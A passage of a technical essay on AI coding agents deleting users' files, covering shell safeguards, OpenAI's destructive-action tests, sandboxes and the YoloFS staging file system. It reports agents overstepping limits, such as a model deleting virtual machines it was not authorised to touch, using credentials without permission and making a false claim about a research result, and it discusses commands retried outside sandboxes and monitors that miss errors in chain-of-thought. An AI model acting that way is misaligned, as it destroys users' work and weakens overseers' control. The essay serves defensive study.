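Because `clean` comes before `||`, Bash ignores `set -e` throughout the function. If `build` is missing, `cd` fails and `rm` empties the directory the script was already in. The error message after `||` doesn't appear either, because `rm` succeeded. If the last line were just `clean`, without the error handling, the script would stop at `cd`. The Open Group's standard advises against relying on `set -e` within functions and gives a similar example, with a server that fails to start.

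Defenders of strict mode reply that Bash's default is worse. *Use Bash Strict Mode (Unless You Love Debugging)* points out that an unhandled error halts a Java or Python program, while Bash runs the next line. If the last line succeeds, the script reports success. In *Shell readability strict mode*, jmmv (2018) recommends `set -eu` for most scripts and `pipefail` only for those that already depend on Bash. Limiting `pipefail` to Bash scripts is less important now, because POSIX has included it since 2024.

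The wiki's contributors disagree about `set -e`. GreyCat and geirha tell readers to check for errors by hand, while rking recommends using `set -e` and learning its pitfalls. Jane Street, a trading firm, takes a similar position to rking's and warns that the options can give a false sense of security. Oils' *YSH Fixes Shell's Error Handling (errexit)* calls the rule that disables `set -e` a design mistake. It proposes a new shell, YSH, which stops at every error unless the programmer specifies otherwise, but that doesn't help an agent whose harness starts Bash.

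For deletions, the critics are right to prefer explicit checks to `set -e`. `cd build && rm -rf ./*` is safe both inside the function above and in a new shell with no options set. `set -e` is still useful as a backup for unanticipated failures. Most of the criticism doesn't apply to `set -u` and `${DIR:?}`, since neither depends on whether a nonzero status matters.

### What `rm` refuses to delete

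GNU `rm` refuses to delete `/` because of its `--preserve-root` option. GNU's *Treating / specially* gives the example `rm -rf / tmp/junk`, which contains the same stray space as Bumblebee's script. According to *Since when do the POSIX and GNU rm not delete*, GNU added the option in 2003 and made it the default in 2006.

keyvin's Ubuntu 14.04 therefore had this protection, but it didn't help, because Bash expanded `/*` before `rm` started. A shell is in a better position to notice the star, and zsh does ask for confirmation before `rm` with a path ending in `/*`, but only when a person is typing at a prompt.

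Two further options in GNU `rm` could have limited the damage. `--one-file-system` skips any directory on a different file system from the argument `rm` is deleting. keyvin's backup drive was attached under `/media`, and the Mythic Society's Windows drives were under `/mnt`, so `rm` would have skipped them all. `--preserve-root=all` also rejects an argument that is the top of a separate file system, such as `/home` on its own partition. Neither option protects a home directory on the same file system as the directories above it.

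The `-I` option makes `rm` prompt once before a recursive deletion. Some users alias `rm` to `rm -I` to make this the default. The alias doesn't protect against `rm -rf`, because the later `-f` cancels the earlier `-I`.

### Moving files to a trash folder

Every guard so far has to recognise a bad deletion before it happens. Moving files to a trash folder instead makes the deletion reversible, whatever caused it. On Linux, a user with the trash-cli package could put this function in a startup file:

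```
rm() { trash-put "$@"; }
```

Claude Code applies functions from the startup file to each command, so `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"` on a system set up this way would have called the replacement. But the function replaces only an `rm` that this shell runs by name, so it does not affect `/bin/rm`, `find -delete`, or a Python script that removes files itself. It would not have saved the Mythic Society's archive either, because `rm` ran in an inner shell that did not have the function.

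The trash folder is normally inside the home directory, so an attempt to move the whole home directory to the trash fails, because a directory can't be moved into itself. For most of the HOME sequences, that is a good result. Trash programs usually find the folder through HOME, so if an agent has set HOME to a scratch directory, the files it deletes go to a trash folder there and are permanently lost when something removes the scratch directory.

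Moving files to the trash doesn't free disk space. Agents create and delete large build directories all day, and Guillemot's trouble began when their temporary files filled his disk. Someone eventually has to empty the trash, and an agent given that job needs a command that deletes permanently.

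## Training and instructing models to avoid these errors

Strict modes and trash folders limit the damage a bad command can do. The company behind a coding agent can also try to make the model write fewer bad commands, and it has three ways to do this:

- A *written instruction* is text that the harness sends to the model along with the user's request, such as a rule never to store a temporary path in HOME. The company can change it in minutes, and the model itself stays the same.
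- *Training on examples* adjusts the model so that it produces output similar to the examples. One example might pair a request for an isolated test with commands that keep the scratch path in a variable called `scratch`.
- *Reinforcement learning* lets the model attempt tasks, scores each attempt, and makes the actions in high-scoring attempts more likely. To discourage deletions, the company lowers the score of any attempt that destroys something it should have kept.

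Someone has to anticipate an error to write an instruction or example that addresses it. Reinforcement learning only requires a way to recognise a bad result, so it can also discourage errors that nobody has described. But it can only penalise errors that the model makes during training.

### OpenAI's fixes of August 2026

OpenAI made four changes after the July deletions. According to Daily News, it instructed Codex not to reuse system variables, strengthened automatic checks on high-risk deletion commands, and added reinforcement learning against destructive behaviour. The fourth change protects users from entering full-access mode by accident. Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026), citing The Decoder, says that as part of the checks, Codex verifies the target of any deletion command before running it.

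Only the instruction and the reinforcement learning affect what the model writes, while the other two changes limit what happens once it has written a command.

Sottiaux had promised much of this in July. According to Techzine, he announced safer permission settings, further safeguards and an update to the developer message, which contains the company's instructions to the model. He did not blame users who had turned off the sandbox. Slashdot quotes him as saying that even in full-access mode this was "of course not how we want the system to behave".

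In Sottiaux's account, the model wrote the commands itself, so there was no cleanup routine to correct. OpenAI can make the mistake less likely or block the resulting command, but it can't remove the mistake from the model as a programmer removes a bug from a script. Renascence instead says OpenAI "patched" a bug in which a cleanup routine ran in the wrong directory, which suggests a faulty line in prewritten code.

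Neither Daily News nor Renascence gives a rate of deletions before or after the changes, and OpenAI does not seem to have published one. It is also unclear when the new training reached users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on new ChatGPT versions of the model, says that Codex was still running the July versions on 6 August. It contains no test of destructive actions. The added training may have reached Codex later in August, or only with the next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

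### What the instruction can cover

The rule about system variables has an advantage over many safety instructions, because the model can tell from the command alone whether the rule applies. Craig's instruction to leave his live files alone failed because Claude Code didn't know which files were live, but `export HOME=$(mktemp -d)` breaks the rule whatever is on the disk. Following the rule would prevent four of the five HOME sequences.

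A rule about changing HOME needs careful wording, because many tests require a temporary HOME. A model that may never change HOME can't run those tests properly, and it has a reason to ignore the rule when a user asks for one of them. A better rule would allow `HOME="$scratch" ./run-tests` and forbid `$HOME` in a delete command. Neither Daily News nor Renascence quotes OpenAI's wording.

OpenAI's rule covers only one kind of error, however well it is worded. It doesn't address the PowerShell backslashes or the 614 junctions, and it wouldn't clearly apply to Guillemot's deletion, which the press account blames on an ordinary variable. A longer list of rules would cover more cases, but a model can follow a rule only when it detects that the rule applies. OpenAI's examples of forbidden commands did not help when Codex ran a session log as a script, because the model did not detect that it was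 running commands from the log.

### OpenAI's destructive-action test

OpenAI was training its models to avoid destroying data long before the HOME deletions. It describes this work in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025), published in September with GPT-5-Codex, has no test of accidental deletion. It mentions data destruction only as something an attacker might cause by hiding instructions in text the model reads. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), published two months later, treats accidental deletion as a separate risk. It warns that a request such as "clean the folder" can lead an agent to run dangerous commands, and gives `rm -rf` and three Git commands as examples.

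The training was narrower than that warning. OpenAI had noticed that its models were more likely to attempt something destructive when they came across edits made by the user during a task. It responded in three steps:

1. During reinforcement learning, a second model played the user and made edits that conflicted with the agent's work.
2. The agent received a reward if it finished without reverting those edits.
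3. OpenAI then tested whether the trained model preserved a user's changes and avoided destructive actions.

Suppose the agent is rewriting `prices.py` and the simulated user changes a tax rate in the same file. If the agent restores its own earlier version of the file, it deletes the user's change and loses the reward, which it would have kept by leaving that change in place.

OpenAI has reported results from the test for most of its coding models since then. A score of 1 would mean that the model never did anything destructive:

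| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90, later 0.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 |

One of the two scores for GPT-5.5 comes from its own card, and the other comes from the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI explains that it retests recent versions of older models, so results can vary slightly. Differences of one or two points in this table therefore mean little.

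These scores don't measure the risk in ordinary use, because OpenAI deliberately creates conflicts that most sessions never contain. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a blog post on the model's release, Zvi welcomed the rise to 88% but said the remaining 12% was too high for comfort. That is a fair comment on how the model behaves in a conflict, but the 12% is not the share of all sessions that end with lost data.

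### How much the training achieved

Training with the simulated user apparently raised the score by a few points. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the first model for which OpenAI describes this training, scored five points more than GPT-5.1-Codex. But GPT-5.1-Codex had already gained four points over its predecessor, so some of the later gain may have come from general improvements in the models. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same training for GPT-5.2-Codex, which gained one point.

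The largest gain, 12 points, came when OpenAI combined the training with a written instruction. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company added text to the Codex command-line program telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. The model was also new, so the gain can't all be attributed to the instruction, but the same training without the instruction had earlier produced a gain of only one point.

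According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company had tested and deployed earlier models with extra cautious prompting, but for GPT-5.6 it relied on training instead so that the model could work more independently. Sol scored 0.83, which OpenAI calls "slightly below" GPT-5.5's 0.88. If the score is the share of attempts that succeeded, failures rose from 12% to 17%. The smaller GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, scored 0.81 and 0.73.

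The score rose sharply when OpenAI added an instruction and fell when it removed the cautious prompting. This is weak evidence that training had not made the instruction unnecessary, because the model also changed each time and OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts it ran. A proper comparison would test one model four ways, with and without the training and with and without the instruction.

An agent could get a perfect score on this test by never changing a file. The GPT-5.6 card therefore adds a stricter measure, which counts an attempt only if the model also completes the task correctly. GPT-5.5 and Sol both scored 0.44. If the two scores describe the same attempts, Sol left the user's data alone but failed at the task in 39% of them, and GPT-5.5 did so in 44%. Some of GPT-5.5's lead in avoiding damage would then come from attempts that failed at the task.

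### Protection that did not carry over

All of this training concerned edits in a project folder. A second test gives some reason to doubt that it also makes a model less likely to delete a home directory.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a harder situation, in which an agent must undo its own work after a long session while somebody else has been changing files in the same place. OpenAI notes that destructive actions can be especially common in tasks like this, which involve reverting files or cleaning up. It gives two scores, one for preserving the user's work and one for "perfect reversion", which presumably means that the agent undid all of its own changes and nothing else:

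| Model | Original test | User's work preserved | Perfect reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than GPT-5.2-Codex at leaving a user's edits alone during ordinary work, but it destroyed the user's work even more often when it had to clean up after itself. The improvement did not carry over to cleanup even though both tests involved the same kind of files in the same kind of folder. Deleting a home directory because of a mix-up over a variable has even less in common with ordinary work, so the improvement may do even less to prevent it.

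The same table contains the best evidence that targeted training works. OpenAI trained its agents to revert their own changes while protecting a simulated user's work, and GPT-5.5 scored almost three times as high as GPT-5.4 Thinking for perfect reversion. But the score for preserving the user's work, which is the one that matters to someone who might lose files, rose only from 0.53 to 0.57. GPT-5.5 still failed to protect the user's work in 43% of these sessions, though OpenAI chose them to be difficult.

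### Sol and the wrong virtual machines

OpenAI also looks for destructive behaviour in realistic sessions. For the GPT-5.6 card, it took the opening parts of its own staff's coding sessions and had GPT-5.5 and Sol each continue from the same point. Because actually running the commands could have damaged OpenAI's systems, a third model simulated their output, using a copy of the code and a record of the original session. A monitoring program then rated the two models' actions on a scale from 0 to 4.

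Level 3 means misaligned behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Level 4 requires a broader harmful plan, and OpenAI has not seen Sol reach it. Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found a similar increase when it monitored its staff's real use of the model. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low.

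The simulation was fairly realistic. When OpenAI showed Sol a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, Sol picked the simulated one 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The card describes one deletion in detail. A user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find machines with those names where it looked, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that one machine may have held work not saved elsewhere, and it stopped when the user objected. The card's other examples concern a false claim about a research result and the use of login credentials without permission.

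Sol knew that the virtual machines had different names from the ones the user had given. In the HOME deletions, by Sottiaux's account, the model meant to delete a temporary directory and deleted the wrong directory by mistake. A rule to ask before changing the target of a deletion would address the virtual machine error, but it wouldn't help a model that believes it already has the right target.

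OpenAI suspects that Sol's persistence was partly responsible, since the model keeps trying for longer than GPT-5.5 at the highest reasoning settings. System prompts that emphasise persistence can make the problem worse, so a user who tells an agent to keep going until everything is finished may undo some of the benefit of telling it to be cautious.

The earlier cards already gave a reason not to rely on the destructive-action score alone. GPT-5.5 scored higher than GPT-5.4 on that test, but Zvi, in *GPT 5.5*, read OpenAI's results from staff sessions as backsliding because the newer model was more inclined to take aggressive actions.

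Monitoring can also miss this error, because OpenAI judges these sessions by the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts. Sol describes its planned deletions more openly than GPT-5.5 does, which helps the monitor. But a model that has confused two values of HOME would write that it is about to remove a temporary directory. The invented output wouldn't reveal the error either, since a successful `rm` is normally silent.

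### When deletion costs nothing

The way companies train coding agents may be one cause of these errors. An agent usually practises in a container, a small isolated system that the company deletes after each attempt. The container's home directory holds no photographs or unfinished work. If an agent fixes a bug and then runs `rm -rf "$HOME"`, the attempt can still earn a full score because the bug is fixed.

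Deleting the home directory in the middle of an attempt would often cause problems, because a later command might need something in it and fail, but at the end of an attempt there are no later commands. Kudish's loss began at that stage, when Sol had finished its task and started to clean up.

OpenAI has not said whether training taught Sol to be careless in this way, but its 2025 observation that its models tended to act destructively when a user's edits appeared fits the idea. An agent that always trains alone loses nothing by reverting a change it doesn't recognise. Adding a simulated user to the training environment meant that such a revert could lose the user's work.

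The same approach could work for home directories, and the HOME error is unusually easy to check. A company could train against it like this:

1. Fill the container's home directory with ordinary-looking files and record what they contain.
2. Set a task that calls for a temporary HOME and some cleaning up.
3. When the agent finishes, compare the files with the record.
4. Give the attempt a low score if any file that the task did not concern is missing or different.

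The check doesn't require a person or model to judge the agent's reasoning, and it works regardless of how the files disappeared. Penalizing particular commands, such as `rm -rf "$HOME"`, would be weaker because it would miss a Python script that deletes the same files, and the agent could earn a better score by switching to such a script.

The container also has to behave like the product. If the company trained the agent in a single persistent shell, sequence (a) would remove only the scratch directory. The attempt would earn a full score, so training would encourage a habit that is dangerous when each call gets a new shell.

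Penalizing an agent for deleting the wrong files may teach it to delete nothing and let temporary files pile up. To prevent this, the score would have to reward the agent for removing its own scratch directory as well as for keeping everything else.

### Measuring a rare failure

Sottiaux said that the deletions happen "extremely rarely", which would make it hard to train models to avoid them and to show that the training had worked. If they happened in one session in 100,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, a million training attempts would include about ten deletions, so reinforcement learning would have very little to penalise. This is a good reason to design tasks in which the mistake is likely.

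The rarity of these deletions is also a problem for tests that use ordinary sessions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. If a model deletes a home directory once per 100,000 sessions, a test of that size has a 58% chance of containing no such deletions. Even if Astra never deleted a home directory in 54,000 tasks, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 18,000.

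The result for Astra is still encouraging. In tests of browsing and office work, OpenAI also found it much less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. But OpenAI made many changes between the two models, including to the data in the first stage of training and the scoring in reinforcement learning, so these results don't show that the August measures caused the improvement. Astra is also less likely than Sol to write incriminating things in its chain of thought. If the monitor relied on that text, as it did for Sol, it may have raised fewer flags partly because the reasoning revealed less. A few days after the release, OpenAI added a note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting.

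Comparisons between companies are harder still. *GPT 6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a commentary on the card, judged Sol much worse in this area than Anthropic's Opus and Fable. OpenAI's destructive-action scores cover only its own models, so they can't confirm that.

A company could measure the HOME error more efficiently by splitting the rate into two parts:

rate of deletions = share of sessions with a confusing HOME × share of those in which the model deletes the real directory

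If a confusing HOME arises in one session in 1,000, and the model then makes the mistake one time in 100, the mistake occurs in one session in 100,000. Measuring the second rate on its own takes far fewer runs. OpenAI could take sessions like Shumer's, stop them just before the clean-up, and have the old and new versions of the model continue each one many times in a container with real files. In a thousand continuations, the old version would delete the wrong files about ten times, enough to tell whether the new one had largely stopped making the mistake. For the first rate, OpenAI could count how often agents set HOME before and after it added the instruction, which doesn't require any deletions.

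## Checks and limits when the command runs

However well a company trains its model, some bad commands will still reach the shell. By then the variables have values, so a check can resolve any links and inspect the directory that `rm` is about to delete, which a linter or a guarded expansion can't do.

### Checking the real target

Suppose ana's agent may delete things only inside her project, `/Users/ana/site`, and inside `/tmp`. The agent makes the second call of sequence (a), `rm -rf "$HOME"`, in a new shell that has the real HOME. A target check would work like this:

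1. The shell expands `"$HOME"` to `/Users/ana`.
2. The check resolves any links in that path. There are none, so the path stays the same.
3. It compares the path with the permitted directories. `/Users/ana` contains one of them but isn't inside either.
4. It refuses, or asks ana whether to delete `/Users/ana`.

This function, which works in Bash and zsh, replaces `rm` and carries out steps 2 to 4:

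```
rm() {
  local arg parent target
  for arg in "$@"; do
    [[ $arg == -* ]] && continue
    parent=$(realpath "$(dirname "$arg")") || return 1
    target=$parent/$(basename "$arg")
    case $target in
      /Users/ana/site/*|/private/tmp/*) ;;
      *) echo "Refusing to delete $target" >&2; return 1 ;;
    esac
  done
  command rm "$@"
}
```

The function resolves the directory that contains the target but not the target itself, because `rm` removes a link without following it. It lists `/private/tmp` because `/tmp` on a Mac is a link to that directory. If the list had `/tmp/*` instead, the function would block every legitimate clean-up there. Each star needs a slash before it, because `/Users/ana/site*` would also allow `/Users/ana/site-backup` to be deleted.

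The function stops all five main HOME sequences, including those that get past strict mode and a readonly HOME. It would also stop a command like the one run on Shumer's Mac, which named the home directory without using a variable. GNU `rm` makes the same kind of check, but it only refuses to delete `/`.

### Where the check has to sit

In the second call of sequence (a), the available information depends on where the check is:

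| Position of the check | What it receives |
|---|---|
| In the harness, before the shell starts | `rm -rf "$HOME"` |
| In a replacement for `rm` | `/Users/ana` |
| In the operating system | A request to delete each file, such as `/Users/ana/Documents/tax.pdf` |

A harness that expands `$HOME` before running the command would get the right path in this call, because the new shell starts with the real HOME. It would get the wrong path if the agent set HOME to a scratch directory, ran its tests and deleted `$HOME`, all in one call. The harness would then treat a safe deletion as an attempt to delete the real home directory. To get the value of HOME at the `rm` line, it would have to run the earlier lines.

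The replacement for `rm` has the right value, but both it and the function that moves files to the trash miss deletions made another way, such as by a Python script. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 52 of them, a filter on the command's text failed because different commands can have the same effect, or one command can have many effects. UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing* lists as a common misunderstanding the belief that a rule against `rm -rf` will always protect a user's files.

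A check in the operating system covers all these routes, because every program needs the operating system to delete a file. It also closes a small gap in the function above, where another process could replace a directory with a link between the check and the deletion. Some harnesses also have a second model review risky commands before they run.

### How a sandbox limits the damage

A sandbox uses the operating system to restrict a command to permitted directories, so it works no matter why the path is wrong. The limits also apply to any scripts and programs the command starts, as Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains.

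If ana's agent runs sequence (a) in a sandbox, `rm` goes through her home directory and fails on everything outside the project and the temporary directories, so her photographs survive. But the project is inside her home directory, so `rm` empties it and she loses her work on the site. `rm` also prints errors for the files it couldn't delete, which could alert the model to the mistake.

How much of the project ana can restore depends on the product. According to OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation*, Codex makes `.git` read-only inside the sandbox, so anything she has committed to Git survives, but Codex has to leave the sandbox to make a commit. Claude Code protects only the hooks and configuration inside `.git`, so `rm` could delete the stored commits.

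The defaults differ in other ways too:

| | Codex | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | On | Off until the user turns it on |
| Where commands can write | The project and temporary directories | The same, plus directories the user has added |
| Network | Off | Through a proxy that checks each host |
| Windows | Has a Windows sandbox | Works only inside WSL2 |

OpenAI recommends starting Codex in read-only mode in a folder without version control. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes the Claude Code settings. Craig, whose files Claude Code deleted through Windows junctions, could have used the sandbox only by running Claude Code inside WSL2.

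Even with Claude Code's sandbox on, a command may run outside it. Anthropic says Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default if a required package is missing. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may retry it outside. In Manual mode the user has to approve the retry, but in `bypassPermissions` mode it normally runs without a prompt. A rule that allows a command also approves its retry. Users can turn off both fallbacks.

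The Mythic Society's command used `sudo`, which doesn't work under bubblewrap, the tool that Claude Code uses for its Linux sandbox. So the sandbox would probably have blocked the deletion, but somebody might then have read the same misleading text and approved a retry.

Retrying a command outside the sandbox can change which files it deletes. Claude Code sets TMPDIR to its own temporary directory for sandboxed commands, while other commands normally get TMPDIR from the user's shell. `rm -rf "$TMPDIR"/*` may therefore empty one directory inside the sandbox and a different one outside it. If the user's shell has no value for TMPDIR, Claude Code supplies one, which prevents a repeat of the Steam error.

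*External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) presents three prototypes that run every command in a separate Linux system. Commands can reach only the folders and network hosts that the user allows. This protects particularly well against the HOME error, because the separate system can have its own home directory. An agent that deletes `$HOME` there deletes a disposable directory, unless the user has shared the real one.

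### Why users turn sandboxes off

When Wiesen joined the Codex team in September 2025, Codex had no sandbox for Windows (*Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*). Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or choose full-access mode. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes versions of the sandbox for macOS, Linux and Windows.

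Zhong and colleagues found reports of sandboxes that blocked test suites, builds and access to graphics processors. The harness then offers to run the failed command outside the sandbox, and after enough of these prompts some people turn the sandbox off. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. One Cursor user disabled deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

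Approval prompts are also hard to judge. When Zhong and colleagues asked Codex to replace one word in one file, it requested approval for a long line of shell code that included error handling and a search. Choosing the option to stop asking would have approved every later command that began with `sed -i`, which edits files in place.

### YoloFS

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system for Linux that lets an agent's commands run but delays their permanent effects. It has three main parts:

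- *Staging* keeps the agent's changes apart from the real files. If a command deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as missing in the agent's view but leaves the original on the disk. The user later reviews the changes and either commits or discards them. The agent can't commit them itself.
- *Snapshots* record the state after each command. YoloFS gives the agent a list of the files that the command created, changed or deleted, and the agent can go back to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes, so the agent can also reverse a mistaken return.
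- *Progressive permission* controls access to particular paths, including reads, which nobody can undo. The user can allow a path, make it read-only, block it, or have YoloFS ask before any access or only before writes. If a program reaches a path that needs a decision, YoloFS pauses it and shows the user the path. The user can answer once or save the answer as a rule.

By default, YoloFS asks for permission before a program accesses the home directory. On a Linux machine, the second call of sequence (a) should therefore trigger a prompt that names `/home/ana`, although the command's text mentions only `$HOME`. If ana allowed the deletion, her files would disappear only from the agent's view. The model would then receive a list of the deleted files, whereas `rm` normally prints nothing, and could go back to the previous snapshot. This follows from the design, but Zhong and colleagues didn't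 test a HOME deletion.

Staging adds little time. YoloFS read and wrote large files at speeds within about 2% of those of ext4, the ordinary Linux file system underneath it. In a test that built and edited the Linux kernel, the main delay was the 3.5 seconds it took to commit more than 100,000 files. But a staged deletion frees no disk space until the user commits it.

### Eleven commands with hidden side effects

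Zhong and colleagues tested whether an agent would notice damage and undo it, using 11 projects they created, each 10 to 41 lines of code. In each project, they asked the agent to do something routine, such as check the code's style or install a package, with a command that also destroyed or overwrote files. Three commands ran a readable script, five hid the damage behind further scripts, and three used compiled programs without source code.

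One evaluation tested Claude Code with and without YoloFS, using Sonnet 4.6 both times, and compared it with three other agents. The prompt included no instruction to look for damage.

| Agent | Undid the damage | Left it staged for the user | Asked the user first | Did the damage | Failed to run the command |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
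| Codex | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Copilot | 0 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 2 |

In one of the eight successes, a program meant to check the code's style deleted two source files. Claude Code read the list of changes, remarked that the deletions were unusual for such a tool, and restored the earlier snapshot.

In the other three tasks, Claude Code accepted the damage because it looked like part of the job. For example, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and deleted the original. The original was still on the disk, but to keep it, the user would have had to notice the deletion and reject it.

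Codex's 11 questions are hard to interpret. Each time, its sandbox had blocked a command, and Codex asked to run it outside the sandbox. The prompt showed the command but not its side effects, so a user could easily have approved it. The sandbox normally permits changes inside a project, so the block doesn't show that the sandbox had detected the damage.

The comparison between the two versions of Claude Code is more informative, but YoloFS gave the agent both a list of changes and a way to undo them. Testing a third version with only the list would show how much of the improvement came from the list.

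The projects were also tiny. An unexpected deletion stands out in a list of five changes, but a real build can change thousands of files. The same problem affects the user's final review, since nobody will read through 100,000 changes. YoloFS could still hold the originals until the user commits, but a user who commits without reading the list loses that protection.

### Routine tasks

The second test measured how often an agent interrupts the user. Each of its 112 tasks was a single file operation, such as copying a file or deleting a directory. Some paths were inside the project, while others led outside it directly or through a symbolic link. A program approved every request and chose "don't ask again" where it could.

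| Agent | Tasks completed correctly | Interruptions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS reduced interruptions mostly on tasks inside the project, from 0.8 per task with plain Claude Code to zero. It can allow these changes because the user can still reject them later. Outside the project, the difference was small.

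Codex interrupted the user just as rarely without YoloFS. It needed more tool calls, an average of 1.8 instead of 1.1, because it often tried a command in the sandbox and then ran it again outside. The advantage of YoloFS over Codex is therefore that it can undo changes, not that it interrupts less. Because the program approved every request, the test did not measure whether people would make better decisions when shown a path instead of a command.

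### What remains exposed

The largest gap in an ordinary sandbox is that it doesn't protect files inside the permitted directory. In Zhong and colleagues' reports of actual harm or demonstrated attacks, 58% of the cases with a known extent stayed inside the project. Another 13% involved secrets, which a sandbox that restricts only writes would leave readable. Such a sandbox could therefore have helped in roughly 29% of these cases. They include deletions of home directories and whole drives, so the sandbox is better at preventing the worst losses than the most common ones.

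For project files, staging gives more protection because it keeps the originals wherever they are. YoloFS currently works with Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI, but only on Linux. Without YoloFS, a recent commit on a remote server is still a good safeguard because an `rm` command on the user's computer can't delete it.

Remote databases and cloud storage need separate protection. The tests that emptied Lemos's production database could have done so without deleting a local file. Codex's default sandbox would block a connection to a remote database, and most database programs can't connect from inside Claude Code's sandbox either. But a developer whose tests need a database has to let the agent connect to one. If the test data and the production data are on the same server, a rule that allows or blocks hosts can't allow access to one and block access to the other.

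YoloFS can't reverse the deletion of production data from a database, because discarding the staged changes restores only local files. A developer can reduce the risk by giving the agent a database account that can't change production data.
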